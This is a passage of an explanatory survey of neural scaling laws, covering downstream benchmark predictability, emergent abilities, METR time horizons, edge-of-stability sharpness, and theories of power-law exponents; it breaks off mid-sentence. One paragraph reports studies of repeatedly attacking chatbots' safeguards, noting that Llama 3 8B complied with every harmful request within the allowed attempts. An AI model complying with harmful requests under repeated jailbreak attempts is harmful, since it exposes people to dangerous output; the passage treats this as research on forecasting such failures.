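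Researchers often forecast the loss first and then convert it into a score with a formula such as

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here y is the score, x is the loss on text kept out of training, and a, b and c are fitted constants. If the formula holds, a plot of y against exp(c·x) is a straight line.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho checked how often this conversion works. They used results from a 2024 study in which Samir Gadre and colleagues trained models of different sizes on several collections of web text and tested them on 46 benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a transformation of this kind. Only 18 of the 46 (39 per cent) were predictable. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, varied too much to forecast, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve that is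 hard to extrapolate from its early part.

Lourie and colleagues sorted the plots without a numerical cutoff for a close fit, so other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. Reclassifying five benchmarks in one direction or the other would change the share from 39 per cent to 28 or 50 per cent. All the models also came from one study, so 39 per cent is not an estimate for benchmarks in general.

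The same benchmark can follow a law in one study but not in another. Ten of the 46 benchmarks in Gadre's study also appear in a 2025 study by Ian Magnusson and colleagues. To compare the studies, Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of 200 saved models from Magnusson's study on the same web text used for Gadre's. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean law in Magnusson's results but changed direction in Gadre's. The studies differed in model architecture, question wording and the number of answer options. Nobody has changed these one at a time, so the cause is unknown.

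Some benchmarks may show no trend because the models tested cover too narrow a range. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's results but did show one in Gadre's, which covered a wider range of loss. Some of the 28 unpredictable benchmarks might also become predictable with larger models.

Trends can also depend on the text used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one web collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another. The order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text. They also excluded the SIQA benchmark from their comparison because a version of the testing software had marked wrong answers as correct.

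### Emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, especially if the score stays near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rises sharply. If such jumps are common, a small model's failure on a test doesn't show that a larger model will fail too. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

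Suppose a task requires a 20-token answer and gives credit only if every token is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 35.8% |
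| 0.99 | 19.8 | 81.8% |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the chance of a fully correct 20-token answer rises 31-fold if token errors are independent. A short test can make the jump look even sharper. On a test with 50 such questions, a model with an accuracy of 0.80 per token has a 56 per cent chance of scoring zero. The jump matters to anyone who needs the whole answer, such as a programmer whose code will not run if one token is wrong. But a researcher who had tracked accuracy per token could have predicted it.

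Some jumps remain under a smoother measure. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) note that Schaeffer's team itself found that 8 per cent of the BIG-Bench datasets with the sharpest jumps remained emergent.

Du and colleagues found evidence that scores on some benchmarks start to improve only after a model's loss falls to a threshold. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies throughout training, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, all three models followed the same curve, so a small model performed about as well as a larger one with the same loss. Scores on eight benchmarks improved steadily from the start. The other four benchmarks were two collections of exam questions and the English and Chinese versions of a set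 of math word problems. Scores on these four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually.

For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also tried two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score, the sum of squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, was already improving above the threshold and improved faster below it. The earlier improvement is compatible with a threshold, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. If it gives 0.7 to an option chosen at random and 0.1 to each of the other three, its average Brier score is 1.02. If it gives 0.25 to every option, the score is 0.75, which is better. The correct option receives 0.25 on average in both cases, so the model has only become less confident in its guesses.

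Loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so the value 2.2 has no wider meaning. The agreement between four benchmarks is also less striking than it sounds, because they form two closely related pairs.

Chance differences between training runs can also produce jumps in scores. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks generally rose gradually, while the most common score jumped. But the successful group appeared suddenly, when the networks reached three layers.

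A single run at each size can mislead. Suppose failed networks score 5 per cent and successful ones 95 per cent, and the chance of success rises from 30 per cent at one size to 70 per cent at the next. The average score then rises from 32 to 68 per cent. But a researcher who trains one network of each size has a 49 per cent chance of seeing a jump from 5 to 95, a 42 per cent chance of seeing no change, and a 9 per cent chance of seeing a drop from 95 to 5.

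The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. They also found a similar split in an existing language model with 500 million parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones, trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions, and repeated this 80 times. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others scored 25 per cent or more. The loss on the answers also formed separate groups. Every copy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25 per cent or higher.

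The copies that scored near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so this experiment is better evidence about how models learn to answer than about how they acquire knowledge. Format is less likely to explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because one of their steadily improving benchmarks, a reading test, used almost the same format as the exam questions.

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, but some jumps remain under continuous scoring. Researchers still do not know how common these remaining jumps are in the largest models, or how often tests on smaller models could predict them. Random variation between training runs is especially hard to study at that scale because nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times.

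### METR's time horizon

Trends over calendar time are even less controlled than comparisons between model sizes. Developers change the model's size, data, training method and surrounding software from one release to the next. A steady trend therefore does not show which of these changes caused it, and it continues only as long as developers keep finding improvements.

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure it uses, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

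METR estimates the horizon in three steps:

1. It times skilled people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If it has no usable times, a researcher or other expert estimates the length.
2. It runs the model on each task, typically eight times, and records each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. It fits a curve for the probability of success on a task of length t:

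p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The constant h is the 50 per cent horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives an 80 per cent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is about 1.2 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon may therefore be far from reliable on a full day's work.

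The original paper reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR released its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

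The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Growing from a 40-hour working week to a 2,000-hour working year would take about 40 months at the slower rate and about 20 months at the faster one.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treated the tasks as questions and the AI systems as students.

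METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. Across all tasks, length predicted difficulty well, and the relationship was close to what METR assumed. But the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was barely more difficult for AI systems than a 3-minute one.

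Two statistical models predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new horizon estimates for some of these systems fell outside METR's 95 per cent confidence intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

So equal multiples of task length do not always represent equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Where difficulty rises little with task length, a small gain in ability can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

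METR's published horizons don't show this effect because its formula allows only a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found that the logarithms of those horizons, after a change of scale, almost exactly match their estimates of general ability, with an R² of 0.996. Equal steps on METR's logarithmic chart therefore correspond to roughly equal gains in ability. But a horizon in the flat region may be a poor estimate of the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The chart is probably better for measuring ability on these tasks than for reading off task lengths.

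Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR estimates horizons without using release dates, so its method does not build in the trend. However, Nguyen and Fithian's result weakens forecasts for much longer tasks. The 228 tasks they analysed take humans up to about 30 hours, and the curve could become flat or steep again beyond that.

The time a task takes people can be a much weaker predictor of AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which it predicted success poorly for understanding videos, and a 2026 study with a similar result for a broad range of paid work.

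### Uncertainty in horizons and doubling times

METR (2026) examined how much reasonable changes to its analysis would affect its horizon estimates for recent models. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower |
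| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, much less for most models |
| Errors in the recorded task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with a range of 0 to 60% |

Under this formula, a model's estimated horizon can fall when its performance improves. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, which raised its estimate for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply.

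The problem is greatest for the best models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. The November update added longer tasks, but the times people need for them are estimates. In METR's earlier set, four-fifths of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

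Errors of this size could make a doubling time very uncertain. Suppose a model's horizon is ten times that of a model released a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of 3.6 months. If each estimate could be off by up to a factor of two, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.5 to 40, and the doubling time anywhere from 2.3 to 9.1 months. Using more models over a longer period narrows the range.

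However, many errors affect all the models in the same way and largely cancel out of the trend. If every recorded task length were twice the true value, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) confirmed this by reanalysing METR's data while allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis.

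The reanalysis could not test whether METR biased the recorded times by giving harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. If a tenfold increase in recorded length really represented a twentyfold increase for a typical expert, the true doubling time would be 23 per cent shorter than the measured one.

Different tasks also give different rates. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) applied METR's formula to 50 mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing programs. The human time was the geometric mean of the five fastest recorded solution times. The best horizon rose from 0.09 hours to 4.28 hours in about 345 days, and a line fitted to the record-setting models gave a doubling time of 75 days.

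That line is based on seven models. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 had a 90 per cent interval of 1.8 to 9.3 hours, because few of the problems took people longer than its estimated horizon. Using only models that set a record also guarantees that the line slopes upward. Among 20 equally good models whose scores differed only through noise, three or four would set a record when they came out, counting the first. Noise cannot plausibly explain a 47-fold rise, but it could affect the estimated rate. Holmes and Schmitt rightly call their figure a descriptive statistic and not a stable law of progress.

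Benchmark horizons may also overstate what models achieve in ordinary work, where instructions are less clear and success is harder to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from two AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The benchmark figures were converted from a general index of AI capability, which may explain part of the gap. A constant ratio between the two horizons would not change the doubling time, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If so, the benchmark trend overstates how fast models are improving at that work, as well as how much of it they can do.

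### Doubling times selected by quality of fit

A collection of trends can mislead even if each one is accurate. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compiled measures of AI performance, research and investment to show that many are growing exponentially. They fitted an exponential curve to each of 298 variables and kept those that met four conditions:

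- an R² of at least 0.50;
- a positive doubling time, which excludes anything that is falling;
- a confidence interval for the doubling time that is entirely positive;
- an interval narrower than twice the doubling time.

These rules left 158 variables. After removing some less certain estimates, O'Neill and colleagues chose 12 that they considered representative and displayed them beside Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nine of the 12 changed faster than that. The fastest was the size of model needed to score above 60 per cent on a broad exam benchmark, which halved every 3.3 months. That estimate rests on five models, and three of the investment and company trends rest on six or seven data points each.

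The rules guard against pure noise. If all 298 variables were independent random scatter with no trend, only about 2.5 per cent, or seven, should meet the third condition. The more serious problem is that a minimum R² favours fast growth. R² compares the trend with the scatter around it, so a slow trend can fail even if it is real. For ten yearly measurements that typically differ from their trend by a factor of 2.7, R² reaches 0.50 on average only if the doubling time is shorter than about two years. Among variables this noisy, most of those that passed would grow faster than Moore's law because the rule tends to exclude slower trends.

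O'Neill and colleagues published their rules and the number of variables they started with, so readers can see how much they left out. Their 12 examples support the claim that several aspects of AI have grown very quickly. The examples don't show how a typical measure has changed, because 140 of the 298 variables failed the conditions and the final choice was a matter of judgement. To show that, the researchers would have had to report growth rates for all the variables, including those that fell or followed no clear trend.

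The same paper projects AI capabilities to 2030 from METR's 80 per cent horizons. It fits the trend to only the 10 of 32 models with "gpt" in their names. The selection made little difference, since the doubling time was about 7 months for those 10 models and 6.8 months for all 32. O'Neill and colleagues project a horizon about 5,000 times that of GPT-4 and describe this as AI that is 5,000 times more capable. That interpretation is less secure, because a horizon measures the length of a task, and the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that a model can multiply its horizon several times with only a small gain in ability.

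## Laws derived from theory and tested by intervention

A law has much stronger support than a fitted trend when researchers derive a number from theory before measuring it, then change its supposed cause and find that the number changes as predicted. The clearest example in neural networks involves sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss.

### The stability limit of gradient descent

Gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, repeatedly moves the parameters downhill. Each step is the slope of the loss multiplied by the learning rate, η. Suppose the loss depends on one parameter and has the shape of a parabola, ½λx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and λ is the curvature. The slope at x is λx, so one step changes x to

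x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

After t steps, the distance from the lowest point is (1 − ηλ)^t times its starting value. It shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be positive and below 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots the lowest point and lands further away on the other side.

| Curvature λ | Multiplier when η = 0.01 | Multiplier when η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 150 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
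| 200 | −1 | 0 |
| 210 | −1.1 | −0.05 |
| 400 | −3 | −1 |

The limit is 200 when η = 0.01 and 400 when η = 0.005. With η = 0.01 and a curvature of 210, 50 steps would multiply the distance by about 117.

A real network has many parameters, but close to any point its loss resembles a bowl with a different curvature in each of a set of perpendicular directions. On such a bowl, gradient descent changes the distance from the bottom in each direction independently of the others. The most curved direction therefore becomes unstable first, when its curvature (the sharpness) passes 2/η, a limit that contains no fitted constants.

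### Sharpness in real networks

The calculation gives only an upper limit, and sharpness could have stayed far below it. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that under full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses all the training examples, sharpness usually rises to 2/η and then stays at or just above that value. In one run with η = 0.01, a small image classifier reached a sharpness of 200 and began to oscillate in the steepest direction. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but then continued to fall unevenly instead of diverging.

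To test whether the learning rate sets the limit on sharpness, they then changed it in the middle of a run. They trained a network at a learning rate of η = 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and continued until it reached the new limit of 300. A sharpness near 200 in one network could have been a coincidence, like a match between an exponent and a simple fraction, but coincidence would not explain why the sharpness rose to the new limit after the learning rate changed.

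Training with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, provides another test because the same kind of calculation gives different limits. If m is the share carried over, the limit is (2 + 2m)/η for the standard version and (2 + 2m)/((1 + 2m)η) for a variant called Nesterov momentum. With η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, these are 380 and about 136, compared with 200 without momentum. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness levelled off at the predicted limit for both versions and several values of m. The vaguer rule that higher learning rates produce lower sharpness would not have predicted these values.

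The result also held for 11 small image classifiers of different designs, each trained with two loss functions, and for a transformer trained on text. But if the learning rate is low enough, training finishes before sharpness reaches 2/η. Very wide networks also sharpen less, and with the loss function used for language models, sharpness usually drops near the end of training.

For practical image classifiers, however, avoiding the limit would make training very slow. The sharpness of one such network would have risen from 6.3 to about 2,228 if nothing had stopped it, so a stable learning rate would have to be below 0.0009. Cohen and colleagues calculated that training at such a rate would take at least 16,622 steps, whereas it took 329 at a learning rate of 0.16.

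### Self-stabilization

On a perfect parabola, a sharpness above 2/η would send the parameters off to infinity. A real network's curvature varies from place to place, and in 2023 Damian and colleagues showed how this variation can keep training under control. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, summarise their explanation with two quantities. Let x be the displacement in the steepest direction, and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. To a good approximation, each step changes them as follows:

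new x = −(1 + ηy)·x

new y = y + η·(r − s·x²/2)

Here r is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and s measures how strongly sharpness varies from place to place. The term with x² appears because swinging across a valley of sharpness S adds about ½Sx² to the loss. Moving downhill therefore also means moving towards places where S is lower. The result is a cycle:

1. Training raises the sharpness above 2/η, so y becomes positive.
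2. The swings in x grow with every step.
3. Once x² exceeds 2r/s, the sharpness starts to fall.
4. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink and it can rise again.

This explains why sharpness stays near 2/η but not why it gets there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, addresses that question by adding up the change in loss over a whole run. The average curvature along the steps, weighted by the square of each step's length, is exactly

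2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss) / (sum of squared step lengths)

If the learning rate η is 0.01, the loss falls by 2, and the squared step lengths add up to 1, the average curvature must be 196. The loss can fall by only a limited amount, so if the sum of squared step lengths keeps growing, the average curvature must approach 2/η, which is 200 here. In Litman's experiments, the average approached 2/η at four learning rates.

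But if the squared step lengths add up to only 0.04, the average curvature is 100. A run that settles quickly at a minimum can therefore stay well below the limit. The formula holds for any smooth loss, so it cannot explain why neural networks in particular keep moving and sharpening instead of settling somewhere flat, a question Cohen and colleagues had left open.

### Small batches and low learning rates

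Developers almost never use full-batch gradient descent. They calculate each step from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness then does not always settle at a fixed value and tends to be lower when batches are smaller.

Liao and colleagues derived the size of this shift from the two equations above. For the sharpness to stay level on average, the average of x² must equal 2r/s. But every noisy step adds about η²σ² to x², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the steepest direction. The multiplier has to cancel this growth, which it can do only if y is slightly negative. Setting the two effects equal gives

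y ≈ −η·s·σ²/(4r)

Averaging over more examples reduces the noise variance in proportion, so the gap should shrink as 1/(batch size).

With η = 0.01, the sharpness of a small network levelled off at 207.8 under full-batch training, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, batches of 50 lowered the sharpness from 202 to 131. On logarithmic axes, the small network's gap fell with batch size at a slope of −1.27, compared with the predicted −1. The measured noise variance fell at a slope of −1.21, so most of the discrepancy comes from the noise rather than the formula linking noise to sharpness. Liao and colleagues' test of how the gap changes with batch size was more successful than their test of its absolute size, which depends heavily on how they measure r.

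In 2025 Andreyev and Beneventano found that a different quantity, batch sharpness, also levels off at 2/η. They defined it as the average curvature of each batch's own loss in the direction of that batch's slope. This replacement remains testable because batch sharpness has to match 2/η without any adjustable constant, although replacing the measured quantity after a law has failed can be a way to rescue the law.

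*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested where the rule holds. Lee and Lee trained the same network from the same starting weights with ten algorithms and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1, using batches of 4,096 images. They multiplied each learning rate by the algorithm's gain, which is the total effect that one slope measurement eventually has on the parameters. For standard momentum with m = 0.9, the gain is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. After this adjustment, the curves of final sharpness against learning rate almost coincided for all ten algorithms, except at high learning rates, where each algorithm's sharpness followed its own predicted limit, in inverse proportion to the learning rate.

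At the lowest learning rates, sharpness ended below its starting value, and in the middle range it rose by an amount that depended on the architecture. Every run had 200,000 steps, so those with the lowest learning rates made little progress, and some might have sharpened later. Even so, the experiment shows that 2/η describes sharpness in only one range of learning rates. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning should be explicit about such limits, as theories in physics are.

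### Power laws from averaging over problems

Theory can also explain the shape of a curve. Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. If a benchmark contains problems with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average chance of failure is the integral of (1 − p)^k over p, which is 1/(k + 1). For large k this is approximately a power law with an exponent of −1, even though the chance of failure on each problem falls exponentially.

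| Attempts k | Failure if p = 0.5 | Failure if p = 0.1 | Failure if p = 0.01 | Average for evenly spread p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.091 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.00004 | 0.0010 |

After k attempts, most of the remaining failures are on problems with p below about 1/k. When p is evenly spread, these make up about 1/k of all problems.

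In 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues used this reasoning in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* to explain two earlier findings. One team had made models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters attempt mathematical problems thousands of times. Another had repeatedly tried to get past chatbots' safeguards. Both found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate usually fell as a power of k, the number of attempts. When failures are rare, this quantity is close to the failure rate.

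Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially. They also proved that the average failure rate follows k^(−b) if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. If problems are spread evenly near p = 0, then b = 1. A smaller b means that more problems have a tiny chance of success, so the average failure rate falls more slowly.

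The exponent can therefore be predicted from the distribution of single-attempt success rates. The predictions agreed with exponents fitted directly to the average curves, more closely for the mathematical problems than for the attacks on chatbots. They agreed partly because both estimates used the same attempts. Simulated data with a known exponent provided a more useful test. On these data, predicting the exponent from the distribution gave about a tenth of the relative error of an ordinary curve fit, or the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts. This method is more accurate because it assumes a shape for the distribution, including the part too close to zero to measure. The same assumption affects forecasts of rare harmful outputs.

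The theory also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, whose failure rate fell faster than any power law. The model complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so its distribution had no tail of near-zero chances. An experimenter could produce the same effect by removing the hardest problems from a benchmark. If p were evenly spread from 0.01 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, the average failure rate after 1,000 attempts would be about 23,000 times lower.

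The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that such distributions are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty. They add that power laws may attract more attention than messier results.

### Superposition and the width of a network

A similar argument can explain why loss falls with model size. If a network learned only the most common features of its data, such as frequent words, the remaining loss would depend on how often the other features occur. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, so the loss could follow one too.

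Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose a different cause in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. A language model represents each token as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens but the width is at most a few thousand, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. When the model reads out one feature, it also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with that feature's direction.

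The size of this interference follows from geometry. The squared components of a vector of length 1 along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The squared overlap between two unrelated directions is therefore also about 1/m. If the loss comes mainly from squared overlaps, doubling the width m should halve the loss, apart from a floor due to the unpredictability of text.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a small artificial network that had to compress and rebuild lists of features. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights at every training step, or makes them grow if it is negative. With little superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for several frequency distributions, and faster if a few features were much more common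 than the rest.

They fitted a power law in width to four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and obtained an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Converting the corrected Chinchilla exponent for parameters into one for width gave 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the predicted value of 1, but each is below it by at least twice its stated error.

This near match supports the mechanism, because the theory gave the value 1 without using the language models' losses. It doesn't establish the mechanism, for several reasons:

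- The fit has a separate floor for each combination of model family and evaluation text, and a change in the floor can compensate for a change in the exponent.
- Wider models in these families are usually also deeper. Liu and colleagues argue that the losses due to width and depth should fall at similar rates, but they have no formula for the effect of depth.
- Other theories also predict 1/m. If m units did the same job with independent errors, averaging them would reduce the squared error to 1/m of its original value. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.

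They also found that the squared overlaps between token directions in the real models fall roughly as 1/m. But random directions do the same, so an untrained network would show this pattern too, and the result is weak evidence about what training does.

An intervention on real language models would be more informative. Researchers could train models of several widths on the same text, keeping depth fixed and using weight decay to vary the amount of superposition, as in the artificial network. The exponent should stay near 1 when superposition is strong and fall towards a much lower value, set by token frequencies, when it is weak. Because weight decay also affects training in other ways, they would need to measure the overlaps and change them by at least one other method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to individual features.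 In its scale of evidence, the strongest claims about a feature require changing it and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

### Exponents predicted from text

The superposition theory does not cover the exponent for the amount of training data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict it from two properties of the text:

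- Knowing more of the preceding tokens makes the next one easier to predict. With n known tokens, the remaining uncertainty above its floor falls as n^(−γ).
- Tokens that are further apart are less strongly related. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−δ).

The argument has three steps. A correlation estimated from D tokens has a random error of about 1/√D, so a network can detect a relation at distance n only if n^(−δ) is larger than this error. The longest useful distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2δ)). Finally, if the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss above the floor is the uncertainty that remains there, which falls as

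D^(−γ/(2δ))

| Text | γ | δ | Predicted exponent γ/(2δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by language models | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText, Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text should extend the useful distance by a factor of 3.7 and cut the loss above the floor by about 35 per cent.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on different amounts of text from TinyStories and WikiText and found exponents compatible with the predictions. The agreement held for all eight points on the WikiText curve and the first ten of twelve on the TinyStories curve. No constant in the prediction came from fitting the loss against the amount of data, so the agreement is much stronger evidence than an ordinary curve fit.

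The measurements still depend partly on neural networks, though. Counting every context is impractical, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained models. They got consistent values from several architectures, including some that are not transformers. The WikiText correlations follow a power law with a bend, and the researchers used only the part before the bend. The useful distances in these experiments reached a few tens of tokens, far short of the contexts of commercial models.

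*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that the loss can follow a power law without power laws in the data. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of 8,192 points joined by about 50,000 links. At each step, the walk moved to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the correlations along the walk followed a power law, but the loss did. A power law with a floor fitted the loss with about 24 times less squared error than an exponential curve as the amount of data grew, and about 6.6 times less as model size grew. However, an exponential is a weak comparison, and these figures do not rule out other slowly falling curves.

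A program that simply counted how often each point followed another would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D, because averages become more accurate at that rate. This makes a power law in the amount of data less surprising here. The transformers improved more slowly than such a program would, with an average exponent of 0.75.

These results are compatible with Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, because the two theories concern different sources of error. In a random walk, the next point depends only on the current one, so a longer context does not help. All the improvement comes from making better use of one token. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that imperfect use of the available context is a minor source of error in natural text. They checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that this error fell faster than the overall loss. Their theory may therefore give the exponent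 for text without explaining every power law in neural networks.

Barkeshli and colleagues also varied the data deliberately by training on text generated by simpler models of language:

| Training data | Average exponent for model size | Average exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from the frequencies of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
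| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The size exponent fell as the text became more like natural language, while the data exponent changed little once the data resembled language at all. On natural text, the size exponent also varied with the training method, from about 0.35 with a standard method to about 0.5 with one that adjusts the starting weights and learning rates to the network's width. The two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

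The data exponents near 0.5 are not directly comparable with Cagnetta and colleagues' 0.14 and 0.19. Barkeshli and colleagues fit a loss floor for each model size and show that leaving it out can reduce an exponent by more than half. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory includes a floor, but they do not subtract it from the loss when they fit γ and rescale their curves. That is reasonable while the loss is far above its floor, but the exponents could change with much more data.

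The two texts also test only weakly whether the exponent changes with its cause, because the predictions differ by 0.044, with a combined error of about 0.028. A better test would use texts with very different values of γ and δ. The generated texts in the table would be good candidates, because researchers could measure both properties and publish the predicted exponents before training any networks.

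### Scaling collapse

Theories of this kind often predict more than an exponent. If the same process governs models of every size, their loss curves should all fall onto a single curve once each is stretched by the right amount. Physicists call this scaling collapse.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, observed it in transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters. They trained each model for the number of tokens that made the best use of compute at its size. On the horizontal axis, they plotted the fraction x of the run completed. On the vertical axis, they plotted

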